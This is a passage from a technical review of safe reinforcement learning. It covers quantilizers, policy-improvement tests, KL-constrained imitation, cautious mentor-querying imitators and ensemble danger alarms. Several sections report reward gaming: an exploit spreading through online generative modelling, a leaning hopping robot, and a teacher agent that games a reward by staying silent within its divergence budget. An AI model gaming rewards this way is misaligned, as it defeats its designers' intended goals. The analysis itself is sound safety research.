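The 5% also applies to each round separately. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to $k\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 80% after 16 rounds and reaches 100% after 20, when it no longer guarantees anything. Actual errors can be much rarer. Thomas and colleagues found no errors on their own grid or in a simulated advertising task, and an error rate below 0.6% on Mountain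 Car.

### What a passed test says about catastrophes

Cohen, Yu and Wright promise safety only at the policy level, so a policy with a good enough average passes, however bad its worst run is. Their method also doesn't intervene once a run has begun, whereas in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* a cautious policy can take over during the run.

The test can catch some dangers that the data don't contain. Suppose the old policies almost never step off the ledge, and a candidate would do so on 10% of its runs. The trajectories without a fall then have an average weight of about 0.9, because the candidate is less likely than the old policies to produce them. Its estimated return drops by about a tenth, as if the missing trajectories had all earned the lowest possible return. But this works only for dangers that come from the candidate's own choices. If a square gives way once in a thousand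 visits, and both the old and the new policy walk across it, the weights don't reflect the danger, and the agent can learn of it only by seeing it happen.

How much can an agent conclude from never having seen it happen? Setting the chance of surviving $n$ runs, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives the highest catastrophe rate $p$ that $n$ clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

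With 40 clean trajectories (one full round of the grid experiment), $p$ is about 7%. To get it down to 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 clean trajectories, or 750 rounds. Those runs are themselves dangerous, because a policy whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe during them.

Rotation makes this worse because each policy has fewer runs behind it. If ten policies share the 40 trajectories, each has four clean runs, which only rule out catastrophe rates above 53%. Pooling the runs helps if the policies face the same hazard, but one policy's clean record is weaker evidence about another the more the two differ.

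The obvious repair is a huge penalty, so that even rare catastrophes pull the average return below the bar. But the test first rescales returns to run from 0 to 1:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} .$$

If the worst ordinary run on the ledge grid returns −100 and the best returns −10, the two routes, which return −10 and −14, score 1 and 0.956. If the importance weights have a standard deviation of 1, the test needs roughly 1,400 trajectories to distinguish a difference of that size from noise. If a fall instead gives a reward of −1,000,000, the two scores differ by 0.000004, and the test needs more than 100 billion trajectories.

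Even falls become hard to detect. A policy that falls once in 10,000 runs now loses 100 on average, far more than the difference between the routes, but on the new scale this loss is only 0.0001. Detecting it would take about 270 million trajectories, because the returns have shrunk while the noise from the weights has stayed the same size.

### Rotation without a check

Suppose an agent has 20 policies that all look good, and one of them is fatal every time it runs. The agent doesn't know which. If it picks one at random and uses it for 50 runs, it has a 5% chance of disaster. If it picks again before every run, the chance is

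$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\% .$$

If the agent could start again after each fatal run, as in a simulator, both cases would average 2.5 fatal runs out of 50, so rotation would do no extra harm. Rotation is much more dangerous for an agent that can't start again, because one fatal run would end it and each switch is another chance of picking the bad policy. An agent that worked through the whole set in order would be certain to run the bad policy within 20 runs.

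This happens because one policy carries all the risk. If each of the 20 policies had an independent 5% chance of disaster on every run, committing and rotating would both give a 92% chance of at least one disaster. Rotation adds the most risk when most of the policies are good, as the proposal assumes.

Checking policies first greatly reduces the risk of rotating among them. With a test that catches the fatal policy 95% of the time and passes the others, the risk from 50 random draws falls from 92% to about 4.6%. But the same test cuts the risk of committing to one policy from 5% to about 0.25%, so rotating is still riskier than committing to one checked policy.

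In *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods*, Cohen, Qiao and colleagues (2019) developed the idea further as a way to explore, but dropped the statistical test. Their method surrounds a main policy with 20 or 40 variants that differ from one another as much as possible within a set distance of the main policy. On simulated hopping and running robots, the policies earned significantly more on average than with standard training or random variants. On a walking robot, the advantage was not statistically significant. When they reduced the number of variants on the hopping robot from 20 to 2, performance fell and became more erratic. They averaged returns over all the policies they ran, including the variants, so the results include any reward lost by exploring. But an average return doesn't show how often a robot failed.

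### Diverse policies in repeated offline learning

Engineers often can't let an agent experiment in a factory or power plant. Offline learning suits these settings because the agent learns from recordings and doesn't change its policy while it runs. But running a new policy produces new recordings, so engineers can repeat the process and use each round to explore.

Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, built a method around this cycle at Siemens. In each round, the algorithm learns a model of the system from all the recordings so far and trains ten policies inside the model. It then runs each policy for 200 steps and adds the results to the recordings. Besides reward, the training objective includes a safety term and a bonus for diversity,

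$$D = \min_{k \neq k'} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert s_{k,t} - s_{k',t} \rVert ,$$

where $s_{k,t}$ is the state that policy $k$ reaches at step $t$ of an $H$-step run in the model. The bonus depends on the two most similar policies. An average over all pairs would let nine policies stay alike while a single outlier earned the bonus for everyone.

The researchers tested two safety methods on a simulator of an industrial plant. One builds fixed limits on sensor readings into the policy, which is possible only if experts know the limits and if actions change those readings in a known, linear way. The other penalises actions that look unlikely given the recordings. The table shows the cost of running the plant, with standard errors.

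| Safety method | Initial recordings | Without diversity | With diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits, after 4 rounds | 216.5 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 |
| Penalty for unlikely actions, after 3 rounds | 234.0 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |

Costs were lower with diversity in both cases, but the difference of 6.2 is only about 1.3 combined standard errors, and the difference of 2.8 is well within the noise. The clearer effect is that results varied much less between repetitions. With fixed limits, the model's predictions also matched the true costs better, which Najib and colleagues attribute to more varied data.

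The safety evidence is weaker. Najib and colleagues measure performance using only one of the ten policies, which they exempt from the diversity bonus, so their safety results leave out the nine policies rewarded for behaving differently. They also don't compare safety violations with and without diversity. In the version with fixed limits, the protection came from bounds that someone supplied before learning began.

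In the other version, diversity can weaken the protection. The algorithm judges whether an action is unlikely by the spread of past actions, and diverse policies widen that spread. An action two standard deviations from the usual one scores $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would penalise it. If later rounds double the spread, the same action is only one standard deviation away, scores 0.61 and is not penalised. Najib and colleagues mention this loosening as a probable reason why the diversity bonus made less difference in this version. The safety limit also loosens as the agent explores, whether or not the actions it newly allows are safe.

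### Newer ways to check a policy

Work since 2025 has mostly developed the two halves of Diverse Exploration separately. On the exploration side, *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) reports that robots learning in repeated rounds need policies that can collect diverse trajectories and learn from them. Its recipe improved the robots' skill, raising the success rate on a difficult real-world task by 30% in three rounds.

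*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a new policy abstain where the evidence is weak and uses the baseline policy there instead. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its rate of wrong approvals was at most 5%. As in Diverse Exploration, a wrong approval means approving a policy that performs worse on average than the baseline.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust a new policy until it passes instead of rejecting it. They start from a policy with an acceptable level of risk and limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

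$$\pi_\beta(a|x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a|x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a|x)\big) ,$$

where $x$ is the situation the agent faces. A small $\beta$ keeps the agent close to the safe policy, and a large one lets the new policy act freely. The algorithm raises $\beta$ step by step and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the user's limit. It always counts one imaginary extra observation as a failure, to be cautious. The resulting guarantee covers the average risk, with some allowance for how much $\beta$ depends on any single observation.

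The sample-size problem returns because, with that imaginary failure included, the estimated risk from $n$ clean, equally weighted observations can't go below $1/(n+1)$. Forty observations allow a limit no lower than about 2.4%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 9,999. Prinster and colleagues tested much looser limits. One experiment allowed violations 20% of the time. In another, which searched for sequences resembling proteins, the uncontrolled policy soon produced unusable sequences more than 80% of the time, and limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit. Some caution made exploration more efficient because fewer trials were wasted on unusable sequences.

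Vignola and colleagues check each policy against a sample of world models and run only one policy at a time. The agent follows the policy with the highest predicted reward unless it would learn too little from doing so, in which case it must explore. As with SOOPER, the safety proof requires a starting policy that is safe in every version of the environment the designer considers possible.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) comes closer to state-level safety. To count as safe, a policy must satisfy all the constraints with a margin and bring the system back to a known safe set. The agent starts with policies it can already certify and uses what it learns from running them to certify more. But it can't expect to discover safe policies that it could reach only by running ones that might be unsafe. For example, if there is a good route on each side of a chasm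 and the agent can certify policies only on its own side, it can't reach the other route, however many policies it rotates among.

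## Does staying within a distribution of accepted behaviour limit harm?

*Conformal Policy Control* limits how much more likely any action can be under a new policy than under a safe one. Jessica Taylor worked out what such a limit guarantees in a 2016 workshop paper. Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by how good they look and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best one. Taylor was concerned with agents that pursue a badly specified goal, but the guarantee covers any kind of harm, including a fall from a ledge.

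### The quantilizer's bound

Let $b(a)$ be the probability of option $a$ under the base distribution. With $q$ at 10%, the quantilizer keeps the best-looking options that together make up 10% of the base probability, and draws among them in their original proportions. Each of these options becomes ten times as likely as before, and every other option gets a probability of zero. (An option on the borderline gets whatever probability is left over.) The quantilizer's probabilities $Q(a)$ therefore satisfy

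$$Q(a) \le \frac{b(a)}{q} .$$

Now take any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, multiply both sides by it and add up over all the options:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a) .$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know the costs, because the proof works for all of them at once. If the cost $c$ is 1 for options that end in a catastrophic state and 0 for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. With a base risk of 1 in a million and a $q$ of 1%, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. If the base distribution never causes a catastrophe, neither does the quantilizer.

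Suppose there are a million equally likely options, and the one that looks best is fatal. An agent that always takes the best-looking option dies. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1% chooses at random from the top 10,000, so it picks the fatal one once in 10,000 tries on average. Random choice protects the agent by limiting its chance of taking any single misjudged option. But plain imitation would pick the fatal option only once in a million tries, so the quantilizer accepts extra risk in return for better performance. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy that keeps the same limit on harm performs better. Any agent that made some option more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under imitation would break the limit if all the harm came from that option.

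The guarantee is only as strong as the evidence about the base distribution's risk. A designer relying only on test runs would need about 3 million runs without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per run is below 1 in a million.

The guarantee also fails if hidden benefits can cancel hidden costs. Suppose half of a person's ordinary options do 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden good. The person's average harm is zero, but a quantilizer with $q$ at one half might keep only the harmful options and do 1,000 units of harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizers have no guaranteed minimum performance when hidden benefits have no upper limit. The bound on the probability of catastrophe still holds, because benefits from other outcomes don't change how likely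 a catastrophe is.

Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simulated games, each with a misleading reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to keep hopping forward. A standard learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than standard learners at the real task in all three games. On the hopping robot, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1%, which copied roughly the best 38 of 3,835 recorded runs, also clearly beat plain imitation, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These scores are for trained agents, so they don't measure harm during learning.

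A quantilizer can explore recklessly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that moves at random until it has visited every state, then draws at random from the states with high rewards. The random draw protects it from being misled by a few false rewards. On the ledge grid, though, the agent would walk off the edge before it had drawn a state. To limit harm during learning, the agent has to draw its exploratory behaviour from the base distribution too.

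### One choice or twenty

The factor $1/q$ applies to a single choice, and it can compound when an agent makes many choices. Suppose a trusted operator moves left or right with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and exactly one of the $2^{20}$ sequences is fatal. The operator's risk of following the fatal sequence is about 1 in a million.

A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences with $q$ at one half can at most double this, to 2 in a million. If it ranks the two moves separately at each step, again with $q$ at one half, it always takes the better-looking move and has no randomness left. If its ranking happens to favour the fatal sequence, it follows that sequence with certainty. The risk has grown by a factor of

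$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{20} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000 ,$$

although the operator would have made each of those moves half the time.

The factors multiply because the danger comes from a combination of moves. In reinforcement learning, each action changes the state from which the next one starts. Walking to the ledge, for example, takes several steps, and all but the last are harmless. If the harm from each move didn't depend on the others, quantilizing every step would at most double the harm from each move, and therefore the total.

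A designer can therefore get the smaller factor by applying the quantilizer to whole policies and drawing one per run. The agent then has to rank the policies before running them, using a model or existing data. With $q$ at 1%, it needs about 100 candidates to find one in the top 1%. The risk also adds up over repeated draws, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 per run allows a risk of about 1% over 100 runs.

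### Exploring inside a model of valid movements

Some robots already explore by choosing whole movements. In *Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models* (2022), Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar and colleagues taught a simulated arm to shoot a hockey puck at a target and throw a ball into a basket. They started with a few movements that people had demonstrated by guiding the arm, and varied the joint speeds at random to produce 40,000 movements. A generative model then learned to turn a code of two to six numbers into a complete movement. For the hockey shot, a movement consisted of commands for seven joints at each of 69 steps.

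The agent used reinforcement learning only to choose a code for each target. It explored by trying a different code, which made the arm take a different complete shot. This is similar to Jegorova's generator of throws, except that here the agent learned from reward which movements to use.

Ghadirzadeh and colleagues measured safety by counting the steps in each run during which the hockey stick's blade touched the table. On a real robot, such a collision would force them to stop training. Their method caused no collisions during policy training. Agents trained with PPO and SAC, which had first learned from the same amount of recorded data, hit the table in many steps.

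This experiment is useful evidence because it counts harm during learning and gives the competing methods comparable data. But PPO and SAC drew a new random action at every step, which made the arm shake so much that it dropped the basketball. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of staying close to recorded movements from the benefit of choosing a whole smooth movement at once. The method also fixes the whole movement before it starts, which suits a hockey shot better than a task where the robot has to react along the way.

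Ghadirzadeh and colleagues also compared 18 generative models on each task. They scored each model on recall (how much of the variety in the recordings it could reproduce) and precision (how close its movements stayed to the recordings). Recall correlated strongly with reward (0.74 for hockey and 0.91 for basketball), but precision did not correlate significantly with reward on either task. Precision should matter more for avoiding collisions, but the researchers compared both scores only with reward.

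### Steering a model of demonstrated behaviour

Many newer robot policies use diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into actions through a series of small corrections. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) trains such a policy on human demonstrations, freezes it, and then trains a second, smaller policy to choose the noise. On a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, the frozen policy, trained on ten demonstrations, succeeded in 2 out of 10 attempts. After the smaller policy had practised for about 40 runs, the arm succeeded in 9 out of 10. A standard learner that started from the same demonstrations never succeeded.

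The method doesn't have the quantilizer's guarantee. Wagenmaker and colleagues explain that the frozen policy matches the demonstrations only if the noise follows the usual bell curve. Suppose one noise value in a million produces a harmful action. Random sampling would draw that value once in a million tries, but an agent that chooses the noise could pick it every time if it overestimated how good the action was. No factor of $1/q$ limits how often the agent does this. Their robot results are success rates, which don't show whether this happens.

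Other methods deliberately explore outside the model's range. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) describes an agent that explores by adding random "bumps" to each part of a generated action sequence. The altered sequence may no longer resemble any of the demonstrations.

A policy trained only on acceptable behaviour can depart from it even without exploring. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, tested this on four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They set each joint's limits at its lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, so every demonstration stayed within them. They then trained two large flow-matching policies on these demonstrations. On average, one policy stayed within the limits on 51% of steps and the other on 23%, although leaving this narrow range doesn't necessarily damage anything.

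Their solution enforces the limits while the policy is generating an action. The process starts from noise inside the limits, and a safety layer shortens any correction that would cross a limit. For example, if a joint is at 0.8, its limit is 1.0 and the next correction is 0.4, the layer halves the correction. With this layer active in training and use, every step stayed within the limits. The average success rate rose from 75% to 80% for one policy and fell from 83% to 82% for the other. As with Guardian's filter, someone has to supply the limits.

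### When the agent adds its own runs to the data

An agent that only imitates people can't do much better than they do. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks has argued online for a way around this limit, called online generative modelling. A generative model first learns from human runs of a task and the reward each earned. The agent then uses the model to generate runs that should earn a high reward, carries them out and adds the results to the training data. One version aims for the top 5% of past rewards, which makes it a kind of quantilizer.

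Marks gave two reasons to expect this to be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. First, the agent should explore through variations on human behaviour, such as slightly misjudging an angle in a video game. If people never knock over vases, the agent is unlikely to try knocking one over. Second, harmful strategies should spread slowly because the model initially gives them low probability, and this gives people time to step in.

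The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed on both points. Suppose rewards average about 100, and then one run exploits a flaw in the reward and earns 10,000. Branwen argued that the model would immediately learn that much higher rewards are possible, raise its estimate of a top-5% reward and switch to the exploit. Branwen also pointed out that a robot could accidentally drift close to a vase, where the people in the recordings never stood. The model would have no data for that position and could do anything. Existing agents of this type, Branwen added, explore by varying their actions at random rather than as humans do.

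Marks replied that Branwen had misunderstood the algorithm. It calculates its target from stored runs, so the model doesn't guess what counts as a top-5% reward. If it stores 10,000 runs, the top 5% are 500 runs. If one of those uses the exploit, the other 499 are ordinary, and a model that switched to the exploit would predict them very badly. Marks agreed that unfamiliar situations remain a problem and called the idea of human-like exploration an intuition.

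Marks's reply holds for the first update, provided the model fits the stored runs accurately. But the exploit can spread quickly after that. If the agent copies the top 500 runs exactly, it uses the exploit in 1 run out of 500, or about 20 of its next 10,000 runs. Once those runs have replaced the old ones, 20 of the top 500 use the exploit. In the following 10,000 runs, the agent uses it about 400 times, and in the 10,000 after that, about 8,000 times. Each round multiplies the exploit's share by $1/q$, or 20, because the agent's behaviour becomes the new base distribution.

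Marks suggested reserving a fixed share of the data, such as half, for the original human runs. In this example, reserving half lowers the growth from 20-fold to 10-fold per round, which delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. People would still have thousands of runs in which to notice an exploit and intervene, a chance they would not have with a catastrophic state.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

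All these methods rely on a learned model of trusted behaviour, and that model can differ from the behaviour itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study agents that maximise reward while staying close to such a model. (The first author is Michael Cohen, not the Andrew Cohen who worked on Diverse Exploration.) They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

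$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\beta$ is the learned imitator. The divergence is infinite if the agent might do something that the imitator never would. If $\beta$ were the trusted person's actual policy, a limit on the divergence would rule out everything that the person never does.

But an imitator can't learn with certainty what a person would never do. Suppose a careful operator never steps off the ledge, and an imitator trained on limited data gives that step a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence from the operator's policy to the imitator's is only 0.001, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the operator is infinite, because it sometimes takes a step that the operator never takes. A quantilizer based on this imitator, with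 $q$ at 1%, could take the fatal step up to 10% of the time.

The main theorem in the paper shows how a capable agent could exploit this uncertainty. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation that fits the data so far. Write a second one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and after that predicts that the person will pursue the maximum reward.
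2. The data can't distinguish the two explanations, because the event has never happened. If the second needs $\Delta$ more bits of program code, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
3. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues the maximum reward is therefore doing something that the imitator considers possible. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

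Pursuing maximum reward takes little code to describe, so $\Delta$ can be small if the event is simple too. More training data barely helps. Some simple events that had never happened before will occur in the added data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

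They then looked for a similar effect in a real system. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent's total divergence from it was limited to either 10 or 20 nats, a unit of information based on the natural logarithm.

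When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance to start the silence. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used little more of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success. Another language model compared the conversations and rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

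An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator would do in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the imitator. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that its imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test the claim that the best policies for earning reward are simple. Cohen and colleagues also left out one 10-nat agent that earned much less reward than the others.

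Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour assigns to it, and asks for help when the explanations disagree. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. But the imitator is intractable to compute, and where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to substitute a small set of models without a strong argument that the set covers all the explanations that matter.

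## Can disagreement among policies or models warn of danger in time?

The cautious imitator asks for help when its explanations of a person's behaviour disagree. Engineers can get a similar signal with less computation from an ensemble of networks that start training from different random points. The networks agree where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same data, but their outputs tend to differ where data are missing, because nothing forces them to agree. An agent can measure this disagreement before it acts and, if it is large, stop, choose another action or call a person.

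Suppose five networks estimate the chance that a step ends in a fall.

| Situation | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ground | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ledge the agent has often fallen off | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A square with little data | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| A ledge that no network suspects | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

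The standard deviation is high for the square with little data but not for the familiar ledge, so the agent also needs the estimates themselves. The agent cannot distinguish the unsuspected ledge from familiar ground by any calculation on these numbers.

Blind spots of this kind also limit how much voting can help. If nine networks each make a fatal mistake in 10% of situations, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will make it in only about 0.09% of situations. If they all make it in the same situations, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single network. Networks with the same design and training data are likely to share some of their mistakes.

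### Avoiding lava on unfamiliar maps

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, asked whether agents that had learned about a danger on some maps would avoid it on new ones. Their first maps were 5-by-5 grids with one square of lava and one goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava, and either ended the run. In the harder version, the agent saw only the nine squares around it and uncovered the map as it moved.

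An agent using a single Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, still walked into lava on unseen maps after training on 1,000 others. Kenton and colleagues trained nine Q-networks separately and had the agent take the action with the highest average value, which significantly reduced catastrophes. In one example, one of the networks alone would have sent the agent into the lava, but a safe move had the highest average value across all nine. A separate network trained to recognise and block fatal actions also helped. With more than 100 training maps, though, the agent with this blocker reached the goal less often than the agent with only a Q-network, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

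The second test used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on between 10 and 200 levels. On new levels, a majority vote among the five did no better than a single agent, apart from a slight improvement when they had trained on only 10 levels. Averaging their action probabilities didn't help either.

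The five agents' estimates were still useful as an alarm. Each agent estimated how much reward it could expect from the current state, and Kenton and colleagues combined the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those estimates into a score,

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma ,$$

with a threshold at which the agent would call for help. On 1,000 new levels, after training on 10, including the standard deviation made the score better at predicting a fall one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels.

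Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference between the two tests. In the grid, the agent makes the fatal move one step before it reaches the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in lava a few steps later, unable to change course in the air. The alarm was most accurate one step before landing. If they are right, that is too late even for a person who takes over to save the character.

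These experiments don't show that ensembles make learning safe, because they measured the agents' behavior on new maps after learning had stopped. The agents entered lava freely during training, which lasted a million runs for each grid network, with at least 5% random actions throughout. Averaging also removes the variety that the many-policies proposal relies on for exploration, because nine networks whose values are averaged act as one policy. If one of the nine would step into the lava from some square, the other eight can outweigh it in the average, but an agent that picked one network at random for each run would follow it one time in nine.

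### Acting only where plausible mentors agree

The cautious imitator puts a distribution over policies to a different use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed it for an agent that learns from a mentor in a world that never resets. The agent starts with a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the mentor acts, the agent raises the weight of the policies that predicted the action and lowers the others. Then, at every step:

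1. The agent ranks the policies by weight, with $w_1$ the largest. It keeps policy $n$ if $w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more policies.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The agent uses the remaining probability, $\theta$, to ask the mentor to act.

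Suppose the agent is beside the ledge and two policies remain plausible.

| Action | Policy A | Policy B | Average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along the ledge | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Walk away from it | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Step off | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | – | 0.2 |

If the mentor really follows policy A, an imitator that averages the two steps off 5% of the time. The cautious imitator never does.

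The guarantee depends on the mentor's true policy staying in the kept set. If that policy has prior weight $w$, it stays forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. While it does, the minimum probability for each action can't exceed the mentor's. If the mentor never takes an action, that minimum is zero, so the agent won't choose the action itself, and the mentor won't take it when asked. With $\alpha = w/1000$, the agent has at least a 99.9% chance of never doing anything the mentor would never do.

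Actions that the mentor takes rarely are harder to bound. The agent may take such an action itself or ask the mentor, who may then take it, so its total probability can reach $(1+\theta)$ times the mentor's. These factors multiply over a run, as they do for a quantilizer that chooses step by step. If $\theta$ stays at 0.2 for 20 steps, they multiply to about 38. The agent therefore has to ask less and less often, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it does:

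$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le s, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. From this they derive a bound on any bad event in the first $t$ steps. If the event has probability $p$ when the mentor acts throughout, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true policy is in the kept set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\!\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}} .$$

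The bound falls to zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. With four actions, 100 steps, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it drops below 1 only when $p$ is below about $10^{-9380}$. So the formula shows that very unlikely events stay unlikely, but it doesn't give a usable number. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on $w$ disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the bounds. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits for good once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million policies the agent might be following. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, on roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of 20 repetitions. If all the policies started with equal weight, the formula for $s$ gives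 about $10^{50}$.

This is the strongest formal support for the claim that a distribution over policies can limit catastrophes, and it covers the whole learning period without resets. It assumes that the mentor is safe and answers whenever the agent asks, and that the environment responds in the same way whoever chose the action. It also assumes that the mentor's true policy is on the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many settings. The designer must set $\alpha$ below that policy's prior weight without knowing the weight. Watching the mentor for a while before acting can raise that weight if the rival policies soon make wrong predictions.

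The imitator also doesn't explore on its own. It acts on what the plausible policies have in common and leaves the rest to the mentor. It doesn't pursue reward, so it has no incentive to look for routes that the mentor doesn't know.

### Checking one policy in many possible worlds

An agent that has to improve on its mentor needs some way to judge policies that nobody has tried. Vignola and colleagues do this with a sample of $M$ models of the environment, $f^1, \dots, f^M$. Before each run, the agent looks for a policy $\pi$ whose expected cost is acceptable in all of them:

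$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M .$$

Here $d$ is the cost budget and $\Delta$ is a margin for the gap between the real environment and the closest model in the sample.

The proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. If a single random draw is close with probability $q$, all $M$ draws miss with probability $(1-q)^M$. A designer who accepts a failure probability of $\delta$ therefore needs

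$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)} .$$

However, $q$ can shrink exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Suppose a draw gets each quantity right one time in ten, and the state has seven quantities, as it does for a small race car. Then $q$ is one in 10 million, and 95% confidence requires about 30 million models. Vignola and colleagues describe their own formula for $M$ as a worst case and find that far fewer models are enough in practice.

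The theorem guarantees that, given enough models, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The agent also stops exploring after a finite number of episodes and ends with a policy close to the best one it could reach by moving gradually through safe policies. But this is policy-level safety, since Vignola and colleagues state that the limit applies to the expected cost and not to every run.

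In simulation, the agent used 30 models to learn to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and it stayed within its budget in every episode. A version that checked each policy only against the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks. This comparison is useful because it checks the budget during learning and changes only how the agent uses its models.

The hardware test used SOOPER's race-car task. Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes of driving, under a safe but mediocre policy. They trained five neural networks on the recordings and then let the car learn for 75 episodes, repeating the experiment three times. The car earned more reward than the starting policy and always stayed within its cost budget, which again allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used the average of the five networks' cost estimates incurred higher costs.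 The theorem doesn't cover this test, because nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close to the truth.

### Rejecting what any plausible theory calls harmful

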